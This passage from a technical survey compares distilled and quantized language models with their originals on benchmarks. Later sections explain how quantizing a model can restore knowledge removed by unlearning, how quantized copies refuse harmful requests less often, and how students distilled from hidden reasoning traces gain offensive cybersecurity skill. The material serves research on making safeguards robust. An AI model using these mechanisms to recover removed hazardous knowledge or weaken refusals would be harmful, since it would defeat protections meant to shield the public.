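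The AIME difference is only four problems out of 30, which is weak evidence on its own. Lucky guesses are also a concern, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tracked individual MATH-500 questions. Of 18 questions that the original model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved 7, and R1-Distill never solved 2. Some of these failures are expected by chance, because a model that averages two correct answers in 256 attempts has a 13% chance of getting none in another 256. R1-Distill also improved on questions that the original had never solved, while the reasoning-only student improved little on them.

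The experiment provides good evidence that training only on problems a student can already solve makes it more reliable without noticeably widening the range of problems it can solve. But it doesn't establish that new knowledge explains R1-Distill's wider range. R1-Distill also had a different teacher, more than 25 times as many examples and probably harder problems, and any of these could have contributed. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics, with students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train two students with the same teacher and the same number of examples, one of them only on problems it could never solve before.

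## How close do distilled students come to their teachers in reasoning and coding?

A distilled student can match its teacher in mathematics and short coding tasks but answer fewer factual questions correctly. In Mistral's Ministral 3 family, described in January 2026, a student with 14 billion parameters equals its 24-billion-parameter teacher on elementary Python tasks and beats it in mathematics, but scores 6–13% lower on factual questions. A poor match between teacher and student causes a much larger loss. In an experiment from September 2026, one student closed 80% of the gap with one teacher and only 9% with another. In the two best-documented families of reasoning models, students with at least 14 billion parameters keep roughly 80–95% of their teacher's score on competition mathematics and programming contests, while students with fewer than 2 billion keep little more than half at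 best.

### Teachers and students side by side

The table below labels a model as distilled only if its developer says so. The distinction isn't sharp, because other models also train on text written by models. Qwen3-32B isn't labeled as distilled, although Alibaba began its reasoning training with text from an earlier model, QwQ-32B. DeepSeek noticed many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to train R1's base network.

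The scores for R1 and its six students come from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and those for Alibaba's models from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes students that Mistral made by cutting layers and parts of layers out of the teacher, then training the rest to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Llama student learns from a Qwen teacher that splits text into tokens differently than the student does. That student's row gives the range over seven variants of the method.

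| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Coding | GPQA-Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 55.8 | 71.6 | 36.9 | – |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 67.6 (121%) | 71.6 (100%) | 39.9 | – |
| Ministral 3 | 8 billion | 62.6 (112%) | 70.0 (98%) | 39.9 | – |
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion | 60.1 (108%) | 63.0 (88%) | 33.8 | – |
| Teacher: Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 11.9 | 24.6 | – | – |
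| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 3.3–5.7 (28–48%) | 10.1–13.1 (41–53%) | – | – |
| Teacher: Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 85.7 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 2056 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 80.4 (94%) | 62.6 (89%) | 65.8 (89%) | 1974 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 79.3 (93%) | 63.5 (90%) | 64.0 (85%) | 1766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 76.0 (89%) | 57.5 (81%) | 62.0 (80%) | 1785 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 73.8 (86%) | 54.2 (77%) | 55.9 (67%) | 1671 |
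| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 48.3 (56%) | 33.2 (47%) | 40.1 (33%) | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 10.7 (12%) | 12.3 (17%) | 27.9 (6%) | – |
| Teacher: DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 (88%) | 57.5 (87%) | 65.2 (86%) | 1633 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 (91%) | 57.2 (87%) | 62.1 (80%) | 1691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 (87%) | 53.1 (81%) | 59.1 (73%) | 1481 |
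| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 (63%) | 39.6 (60%) | 49.0 (52%) | 1205 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 (70%) | 37.6 (57%) | 49.1 (52%) | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 (36%) | 16.9 (26%) | 33.8 (19%) | 954 |

Percentages show recovery, corrected for guessing on GPQA-Diamond. Mathematics scores come from AIME 2024 and coding scores from LiveCodeBench, except for the Ministral family, whose scores come from the easier tests MATH and MBPP. Mistral's teacher scores too close to chance on GPQA-Diamond for a stable ratio. Alibaba used both its 235-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models as teachers. Qwen3-8B's recovery in mathematics is 89% against the larger teacher and would be 93% against the smaller one.

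Distilled students fall much further behind their teachers on harder tests. R1's smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% of R1's score on AIME 2024. Qwen3-0.6B reaches 79% and 12% of its teacher's scores on the same two tests.

A Codeforces rating has no natural zero, so the ratio of two ratings is meaningless. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant who is *d* points behind has a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of placing higher. R1's 32-billion-parameter student is rated 338 points below R1, so it has about a one-in-eight chance of placing higher, a bigger gap than its 87% recovery on LiveCodeBench suggests.

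Repeated attempts can close much of the gap when answers are easy to compare. Guo and colleagues had each model answer every AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 55.5% with a single answer to 83.3%, while R1's rose from 79.8% to 86.7%, leaving the student one problem behind. The student's 83.3% also exceeded R1's single-answer score, but R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student's 64 answers would need about 12 times as much computation as one R1 answer of the same length.

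The Ministral students beat their teacher on MATH by 4 to 12 points, although Mistral trained them only to match a teacher's probabilities. This is probably because the listed scores understate the teacher. Mistral found that students learn more from a post-trained teacher, but the scores in its comparison appear to be from the base version.

### One student with three teachers

Most published comparisons of a student and its teacher don't show how well the student did before distillation. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports this for one student that was distilled separately from three teachers. Its scores are averages over two years of AIME and the somewhat easier AMC 2023, with 256 answers to each problem. The student scored 41.6 before distillation.

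| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student afterwards | Recovery | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 60.5 | 56.6 | 94% | 80% |
| R1-7B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 70% | 9% |
| Skywork | 71.1 | 49.4 | 69% | 26% |

The second student reached 70% of its teacher's score, but it was already at 67% before distillation. JustRL and R1-7B are almost equally good at these problems, so the teacher's strength can't explain why distilling from one helped so much more than distilling from the other. The match between teacher and student probably does, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Mistral found that a stronger teacher produced a stronger student in post-training but not in pretraining, which also supports a limited form of the capacity gap.

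The Llama student in the first table closed between 9% and 28% of the gap with its teacher on LiveCodeBench, depending on the variant. On AIME 2026, it scored 0.5% before training and between 0% and 1.3% afterward, while its teacher scored 7.5%. The student trained for only 100 steps, so these results may reflect the short training run more than the student's limits.

A small student can improve much more when it trains on far more text. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes DASD-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 448,000 responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its score rose from 47.4 to 83.3 on AIME 2025 and from 35.1 to 67.5 on recent LiveCodeBench problems. On GPQA-Diamond it rose only from 62.5 to 68.4, which could be chance because the test has just 198 questions. The reasoning model of the same size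 from Alibaba, Qwen3's developer, scored 81.3, 55.2 and 65.8 on the three tests. The student trained by an outside teacher thus did at least as well as the developer's own version, and noticeably better in coding.

The student still didn't reproduce its teacher's behaviour reliably. When the developers gave it 50,000 questions it had been trained on, it wrote more than 1.5 times as much as the teacher on about 15,000 of them.

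### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A developer can also train a small model by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Guo and colleagues tried this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, 40.2 on LiveCodeBench and 55.0 on GPQA-Diamond. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6, 57.2 and 62.1.

DeepSeek's researchers conclude that small models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones. The later QwQ-32B weakens the case that they perform worse. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning and has as many parameters as DeepSeek's distilled student. Alibaba reports that it scored 79.5 on AIME 2024 and 69.5 on AIME 2025, compared with the student's 49.6 on the 2025 test. DeepSeek's experiment tested one procedure on one network, and a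 better procedure or starting point could produce better results.

Alibaba's comparison is cleaner because both runs began with the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had already learned from teachers' text.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
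| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, because the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose on both exams, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. But the model solved only one more problem on each exam, going from 27 to 28 on one and from 25 to 26 on the other, which is too small a gain to establish that claim.

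### Where students fall behind

High recovery on one test is a poor predictor of high recovery on another. The following table compares three students with their teachers, using scores Alibaba collected for its own report. Alibaba competes with DeepSeek, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the tests.

| Test | R1 to Qwen, 32 billion | R1 to Llama, 70 billion | Qwen3-235B to Qwen3-8B |
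|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| AIME 2025 | 71% | 80% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 61% | 40% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns, eight languages) | 46% | 85% | 99% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 66% | 66% | 90% |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools) | 94% | 87% | 96% |

The 2025 exam took place after DeepSeek had released R1 and its students. R1 scored 10 points lower on it than on the 2024 exam, while the 32-billion-parameter student scored 23 points lower and the 14-billion-parameter student 25 points lower. Either the 2025 problems were harder in a way that hurt the students more, or some of the 2024 problems were in the students' training data. Thirty problems a year are too few to tell which. In either case, the 2024 column in the first table overstates how close the students come to R1.

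When the same 2024 problems were translated into 55 languages, R1's score fell by only 6 points, while the 32-billion-parameter student's fell by 28 and the Llama student's by 41. The mathematics hadn't changed, so these students evidently learned to use it mainly in the languages of their training text. R1 itself handles Chinese and English best and sometimes switches to English when a user writes in another language.

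None of these drops is as large in Qwen3-8B, although it is a much smaller model. Alibaba first trained its students on teacher text, both with and without long reasoning, and then on their own answers with a teacher's corrections. DeepSeek trained its students only on finished text. The base models also differ, so the training method may explain only part of the difference.

Factual recall depends more on size than mathematics does. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the Ministral students with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters keep 94%, 86% and 75% of their teacher's score. On Natural Questions, which uses questions people typed into a search engine, they keep 87%, 75% and 64%. The smallest student beats the teacher in mathematics despite these losses. Multiple-choice tests understate the loss in recall, since the same student keeps 82% of the teacher's score on MMLU after correction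 for guessing.

The smallest Ministral also keeps only 45% of the teacher's score on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems about pictures. All the students use an unchanged copy of the teacher's image-processing component, so the loss must come from how the smaller network uses that component's output.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter Llama student that NVIDIA made by removing half the original model's layers and distilling the rest on only about 94 billion tokens. The student kept 49% of the original's score on GSM8K and 34% on a stricter version of MBPP. Mistral's much better results came from distilling on 1 to 3 trillion tokens and shrinking the network in stages. NVIDIA's student also hadn't gone through the later training NVIDIA recommends, so its scores probably understate what distillation could have restored.

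There is little evidence on how closely students match their teachers on long agentic tasks. Students do well on BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly, and even Qwen3-0.6B keeps 66% of its teacher's score. But these tasks are short, averaging about 7.5 calls in the runs by Lian and colleagues. If shortfalls compound, a student that is 94% as likely as its teacher to complete each task would be only 54% as likely to complete ten in a row.

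In DeepSeek's tests, R1 fixed 49.2% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which are taken from real software projects. DeepSeek compared the students only on mathematics, science questions and programming contests. The students also couldn't have learned tool use from R1's text, because R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. DASD-4B-Thinking's developers deleted every teacher response that contained a tool call.

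### A student with 0.6 billion parameters, task by task

An average can also hide which of a teacher's abilities a student picked up. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) examined these abilities separately on a small practical task, turning a news article into a short summary and a set of labels. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and its main teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself distilled from R1. Chaganti trained the student on the teacher's answers for 401 articles, without the reasoning, and ran all the local models at 4 bits.

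Three language models from other families judged the results on 93 new articles. The student closed 58% of the gap in summary quality and took 0.8 seconds per article, compared with 39 seconds for the teacher. The untrained model came within 5 percentage points of the student when its prompt included two or three examples.

On the parts of the summary score, the student closed 92% of the gap in getting the length right but only 12% of the gap in staying faithful to the article.

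Different teachers also passed on different strengths. Students of a same-sized teacher that doesn't reason at length wrote summaries no better than the untrained model's. Yet on the 22 shortest articles, 74% of their summaries were faithful, against 55% for the reasoning teacher's students, which tended to invent details when the source contained little information. Chaganti acknowledges that this difference is only suggestive because it rests on so few articles. A third student, trained through a commercial service with gpt-oss-120b as teacher, used a wider range of labels.

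### Copied style and copied ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of output from ChatGPT and similar sources. Human raters thought the imitations were competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the imitations had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training text barely covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and raters had trouble telling style from accuracy. The study concluded that open models needed better base models or an impractical amount of imitation text to close the gap.

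The pessimistic part of the earlier findings did not hold for R1's students, which gained much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding from text alone. The 32-billion-parameter student even reverses the earlier pattern, with 91% of R1's score on AIME 2024 but only 66% on open-ended requests. Written-out reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the base networks were also better and the training set was larger. Its 800,000 responses would contain five times as much text as the largest set from 2023 even if they averaged only 1,000 tokens.

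Two older conclusions still hold: students are weak in areas their training text barely covers, as the results in other languages show, and their performance depends heavily on the base network. After training on text generated by R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, while the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6.

### Why equal scores don't mean equal models

Developers choose training problems that resemble the tests. DASD-4B-Thinking learned from mathematics competition problems, programming contests and multiple-choice science questions, and its developers then tested it on the same three kinds of problem. A student that matches a larger model on these tests has matched it only on this kind of work. The tests don't measure how well it would do in law, medicine or a large software project.

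Even within mathematics, the choice of problems can matter more than their number. In one of the six pairs that *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) studied, on-policy distillation with 4 problems from one collection gave the same mathematics score as 3,840 problems from another. Four problems are too few to teach the contents of several competitions, so they presumably changed how the student used mathematics it already knew. A student that improves this way may not have learned anything that would help it elsewhere.

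Test problems can also leak into training. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers, it gained less than a point on new problems but almost 11 points on the ones it had trained on, so a leaked benchmark would have greatly overstated its progress. Some of the training problems for DASD-4B-Thinking came from the Art of Problem Solving forums, and that website also publishes past AIME problems. This is a reason to give more weight to exams held after a student's release, though it doesn't show that any test problem leaked.

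Distillation can make a student worse at some tasks, and a narrow set of tests can miss this. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 puzzle tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. On four of them, at least one student scored lower after distillation than before. The four included formal fallacies and some logical deduction puzzles.

Finally, most scores record a single attempt. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled several small students and measured their pass@k before and after. Every student's average single-attempt score rose, but on every test it stayed at or below what the same student could reach in several tries before distillation. On the two easier tests, the gap between the original and distilled students nearly disappeared as the number of tries grew. With many tries on AIME 2026, a 4-billion-parameter student scored clearly higher than it had before distillation,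 while one of the 0.6-billion-parameter students scored lower. That smaller student solved problems within its reach more reliably but solved fewer of the hardest ones.

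## Does a quantized copy keep hazardous knowledge?

A quantized copy probably keeps most of the original model's hazardous knowledge at both 8 and 4 bits, but the evidence is mostly indirect because researchers have rarely tested the same model's hazardous knowledge before and after quantization. They have paid more attention to models trained to forget dangerous or private material, because quantizing these models can bring that material back.

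### What WMDP measures

The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Blind guessing gives a score of about 25%. With this many questions, comparing one run of the original model with one run of the quantized copy can reveal a loss of about 4 points in biology, 3 in cybersecurity and 7 in chemistry.

WMDP is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Its questions cover background knowledge, and a public test can't include the most dangerous details. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers 74% of the biology questions correctly, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Giving that kind of help would also involve long plans, troubleshooting and, for cyberattacks, working code.

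Rounding damages long reasoning and code more than it damages the ability to recognize a right answer, so a quantized copy could do well on WMDP and still have lost much of its practical usefulness.

A low score can also understate what a copy knows. *Attestable Audits* (2025) compared 2-, 4- and 8-bit copies on MMLU and found that most of the 2-bit copy's loss came from answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Among the readable answers, the 4-bit copy got 56.2% right and the 8-bit copy got 57.5% right.

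### Few direct measurements

The obvious experiment is to run WMDP on an ordinary model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. But quantization studies seldom include WMDP, and unlearning papers tend to quantize the model after unlearning rather than the original.

One of those papers does allow a rough lower estimate. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined quantization with several unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and averaged the biology and cybersecurity scores. After the least effective unlearning method, a 4-bit copy still scored at least 43%. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, scores about 50% on the same questions at 16 bits. The copy's margin above guessing was thus roughly 70% of the relative's, and it would presumably have been larger without unlearning.

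General knowledge tests support the same conclusion. MMLU has the same four-option format as WMDP and includes questions on virology and computer security. There is no obvious reason for rounding to affect hazardous facts more than others, so a copy that keeps nearly all of its MMLU score should keep most of its WMDP score. In one of the experiments described below, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 91% of its MMLU performance above guessing after simple 4-bit rounding. If it kept the same share of its WMDP biology performance above guessing, its score on that test would fall from 74% to about 70%.

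This inference is much less reliable for a specialized model or a narrow subject. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found very little loss on medical questions with 8-bit GPTQ. At 4 bits, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 0 to 19.7%, and neither a model's size nor its medical training predicted the loss. BioMistral-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical text, lost the most, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was among the most robust.

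Multiple-choice scores also don't measure whether a copy still recalls exact names or explains things correctly. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often Qwen models invented software package names when writing shell commands. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the rate on one set of questions rose from 40.6% to 43.0% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, invented names became much more common, and the smaller models were nearly unusable for the task. In example answers from Dutta and colleagues, an unquantized 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a physics question correctly, while its 8-bit and 4-bit copies gave wrong answers and justified them with incorrect physics. These answers are anecdotal, but they show a kind of error that WMDP would not detect.

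### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Without limits, this soon ruins the whole model, so researchers use a low learning rate and penalize the model for getting worse at other text. Both measures keep the weights close to their starting values.

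Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, and the largest weight in its group is 0.70. At 4 bits, the quantizer formula gives a step of 0.1, so both values round to 0.3, and the copy has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits, the step is 0.70 ÷ 127, or about 0.0055. The two values get different codes (54 and 58), so the copy keeps the change.

The outcome also depends on where the weight started. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 is just as small, but it crosses the midpoint at 0.35, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights lie evenly between grid points, a change *δ* that is smaller than the step *s* survives with probability

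*δ* ÷ *s*

For a change of 0.02 and a step of 0.1, that is 20%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first reported, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, that quantizing a model can restore material it was trained to forget. In one experiment, they took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Harry Potter novels and used gradient ascent to make it forget them, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. They measured how closely the model's continuations of passages matched the books and how well it answered questions about them.

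| Model | Recall of the text: unquantized | 8 bits | 4 bits | Questions on the books: unquantized | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 28.9 | – | 24.1 |

Before quantization, the unlearned model's recall of the text was 13% of the original's. At 4 bits, its recall was 89% of the 4-bit original's (75.6 ÷ 85.3) and 76% of the unquantized original's. The 13% figure is uncertain, because another table in the study gives the unquantized model's recall after unlearning as 23.8 instead of 13.0.

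Scores on questions about the books show that rounding destroys some knowledge while restoring some that unlearning had removed. The original model's score fell from 59.4 to 36.8 at 4 bits. The unlearned copy scored 34.6 at 4 bits, which is 94% of the 4-bit original's score but only 58% of the unquantized original's. Rounding an unlearned copy can therefore be expected to restore, at most, the knowledge that the original would keep at the same number of bits.

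Among unlearning methods that included a penalty to protect other abilities, quantizing to 4 bits raised the average share of knowledge retained from 21% to 83%. On a set of news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same results as plain rounding. Quantizing to 4 bits also repaired some side effects of unlearning. In the experiment in the table, the model's score on related material it was supposed to remember rose from 33.7 to 51.3. This fits the idea that rounding moves the model back towards its state before unlearning.

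### Is the rounding explanation complete?

Mishra and Mehreen (2026) state formally in *QUAIL* that if unlearning changes most weights by less than half a step, the quantized unlearned model will very probably recall the text about as well as the quantized original. By the formula above, though, a change of half a step has an even chance of surviving quantization, and only a change of a full step or more is certain to survive.

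Mishra and Mehreen examined a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had unlearned news articles. Unlearning had changed its weights by an average of 0.00003 and left 83% of them unchanged, while the step between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.27. So more than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value with and without unlearning.

These measurements also raise a problem for the explanation. Over the same range of weights, an 8-bit step would be about 0.017, slightly larger than the biggest measured change (0.0165). Nearly all the changes should therefore disappear at 8 bits too, yet Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit copies had forgotten about as much as the unquantized models. This may be partly because practical quantizers use a separate scale for each row or group, which makes the steps smaller. But even those smaller steps would erase most of the changes, which average 0.00003.

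Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer an explanation that doesn't require each weight to return to its old value. They treat rounding as a small shift in all the weights at once. In the model they examined, forgetting worked only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, while performance on other text was much less sensitive to small shifts. Rounding to 4 bits can move the model out of that region. The shift from rounding to 8 bits is about 18 times smaller, so this explanation fits the 8-bit results better. The evidence is limited because the published figure covers only two random directions around the weights.

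### Making unlearning survive

To help unlearning persist after quantization, Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate, so that more changes would be large enough to survive, and applied it only to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the Harry Potter experiment, this lowered the 4-bit copy's recall of the text from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on related material from 51.3 to 35.5. With another form of unlearning, the model's score on general factual questions fell to zero.

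Mishra and Mehreen instead train the model until its outputs on the unwanted text differ from the original's by at least half a quantization step. They report that the forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding. They claim that this margin guarantees weight changes large enough to survive rounding, but this is doubtful because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in the output.

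Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning, much as quantization-aware training does, but only for the small share of weights to which forgetting is most sensitive. They also train only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, when unlearning used gradient ascent with a penalty, their method lowered the 4-bit copy's score on material it was meant to forget from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a 4-bit model that had never seen the articles. It also lowered the score on material the copy was meant to keep from 45.8 to 38.9, which is still better than the 32.5 with Zhang and colleagues' remedy. Wang and colleagues tested their method on news, novels and made-up biographies, but not on WMDP.

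Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, tested quantized copies on WMDP. Their method first looks for the layers that contribute most to recalling facts. It then changes one weight matrix in each of four such layers to shift the model's internal response to hazardous text away from the original. To protect other abilities, it filters out changes that would strongly affect how the model processes ordinary text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

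| Model | Test | Original, 16 bits | Unlearned, 16 bits | Unlearned, 8 bits | Unlearned, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | 63.8 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | 43.8 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| | MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | 59.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | 41.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| | MMLU | 63.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
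| Qwen3-8B | WMDP biology | 74.2 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
| | WMDP cybersecurity | 45.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| | MMLU | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |

Hazardous knowledge didn't return at either precision. The 4-bit copy of the unlearned Qwen3-8B scored 26.7% in biology, but it should have scored about 70% if rounding had undone the unlearning. General damage from rounding can't explain so low a score, because the copy kept most of its MMLU score. The Llama copy lost more, about a fifth of its MMLU performance above guessing, but if its biology knowledge had fully returned, a loss of that size would still have left its biology score at around 52%.

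Like KUDA, the older method RMU can keep WMDP scores low in a quantized model. RMU pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards a random pattern. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined it with 4-bit AWQ, Llama-3-8B averaged 27–29%, whether they quantized the model before or after unlearning. With GPTQ, the order changed the score by 18 points, and unlearning worked less well on a model that was already quantized.

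The best-documented cases of quantization reversing unlearning involve books and news articles, not weapons-related knowledge. The unlearning method probably matters more than the subject, because KUDA also worked on the Harry Potter novels. After 4-bit rounding, the model unlearned with KUDA had a recall score of 1.6, compared with 75.6 for the one unlearned with gradient ascent. A plausible reason is that KUDA and RMU concentrate their changes in a few layers, where each weight can move further, but Fang and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

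Their experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary models keep hazardous knowledge after quantization, because they quantized only the unlearned versions. A score near 25% doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since Zhang and colleagues' unlearned model seemed to have lost its knowledge of the novels until they rounded its weights.

### Willingness to answer

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and models can refuse requests they could answer well, so a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. If a quantized copy refuses less often than its original, users may see more of the knowledge it already had, even though quantization hasn't added any.

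*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* measured both accuracy on medical tests and refusals of harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best on one of the tests, but its refusal rate fell by 17.8%, the largest drop in the study. Preserved accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests as often. A model's training affected its refusal rate more than quantization did. Models trained to follow instructions refused 37–75% of the harmful requests, while base models refused 10–31%.

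Rounding doesn't necessarily make a model's output worse in other respects. *Attestable Audits* checked 500 outputs from each copy for toxic language and found 11 cases at 8 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 10 at 2 bits. These differences are well within chance. Using toxic language is different from complying with a dangerous request, so this result doesn't contradict the drop in refusals.

Developers usually teach refusals late in training, and doing so may change the weights only slightly. If so, rounding could weaken refusals in much the same way it weakens unlearning, but neither study tested this explanation.

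## Does a distilled student acquire its teacher's hazardous capabilities?

Training on a teacher's harmless coding and security work can make a student better at offensive security tasks. The best evidence is an internal OpenAI study, which covers only cybersecurity. There appears to be no comparable measurement for biology and chemistry.

### OpenAI's transfer study

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports how much cyber skill a student gains from a teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the study compares what users normally see with the traces the company hides.

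The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Both students started from the same pretrained model. One learned from the teacher's final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries, and the other from its exact reasoning traces. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on these examples, then light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

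OpenAI tested the students after each stage on the cybersecurity tests ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in browser software. OpenAI also varied the inference budget, the number of tokens a student may use. The table gives scores in percent, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

| Test | Training so far | Budget (tokens) | Student of summaries | Student of exact traces |
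|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Fine-tuning | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |

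After fine-tuning alone, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest token budget. With fewer tokens, the student trained on summaries did better, as OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports.

The reversal may come from the length of the reasoning. Full traces are longer than their summaries, so a student that imitates full traces probably writes more before it acts and may run out of tokens when the limit is low, as some quantized copies do.

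Reinforcement learning raised scores more than the exact traces did. On ExploitBench at the largest budget, the exact traces added 6.4 points after fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning added 12.3 points to the score of the student trained on summaries. On both tests, that student then scored well above what the student trained on exact traces had scored before reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, independently found that such further training can erase the advantage of full traces in reasoning.

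Some of these differences could be due to chance. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so if each student attempted every task once, the difference between two scores near 30% would have a standard error of up to 10 points, although partial credit and repeated runs would reduce it. The 4.4-point reversal on that test and the 9.8-point lead at the largest budget are therefore each weak evidence on their own. The exact traces led in all four comparisons at that budget, which strengthens the evidence, but the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same training examples.

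OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The results support this when the student can use many tokens, but they cover only one student model and one kind of teacher. OpenAI plans to test other students and training procedures. Outside replication would be valuable because OpenAI took all the measurements itself and published them as part of its case for protecting that reasoning.

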